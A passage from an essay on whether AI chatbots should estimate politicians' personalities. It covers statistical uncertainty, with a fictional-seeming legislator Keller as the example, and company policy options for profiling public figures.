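So she could be anywhere from about the 2nd to the 94th percentile. If the question is about reputation and the correlation is .87, the best result for very famous people, the range narrows to roughly the 3rd to the 54th percentile. That is informative for a prime minister, but Keller is much too obscure to assume a correlation that high.

An honest estimate of her personality test scores is therefore almost useless to a voter, and a more confident one would be misleading. Readers may also remember "less agreeable" and forget the range. Such estimates are more useful to a political scientist comparing 600 legislators, because random errors partly cancel out in averages, provided the model doesn't make the same mistake about a whole party or about women.

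A company could combine several policies. It could refuse to guess at diagnoses and private beliefs, describe conduct by default, add attributed assessments for people with real power, and keep trait estimates for research that reports only group results. A profile of Keller would describe her committee work, while a prime minister's would also include the arguments about her character. But the company would have to decide who is powerful enough for closer scrutiny and which critics are serious enough to quote. Newspaper editors make such decisions every day, but their readers can see the result and buy another newspaper. Chatbot users see one answer each, so they would have trouble noticing if the chatbot treated one party's leader more gently than another's.
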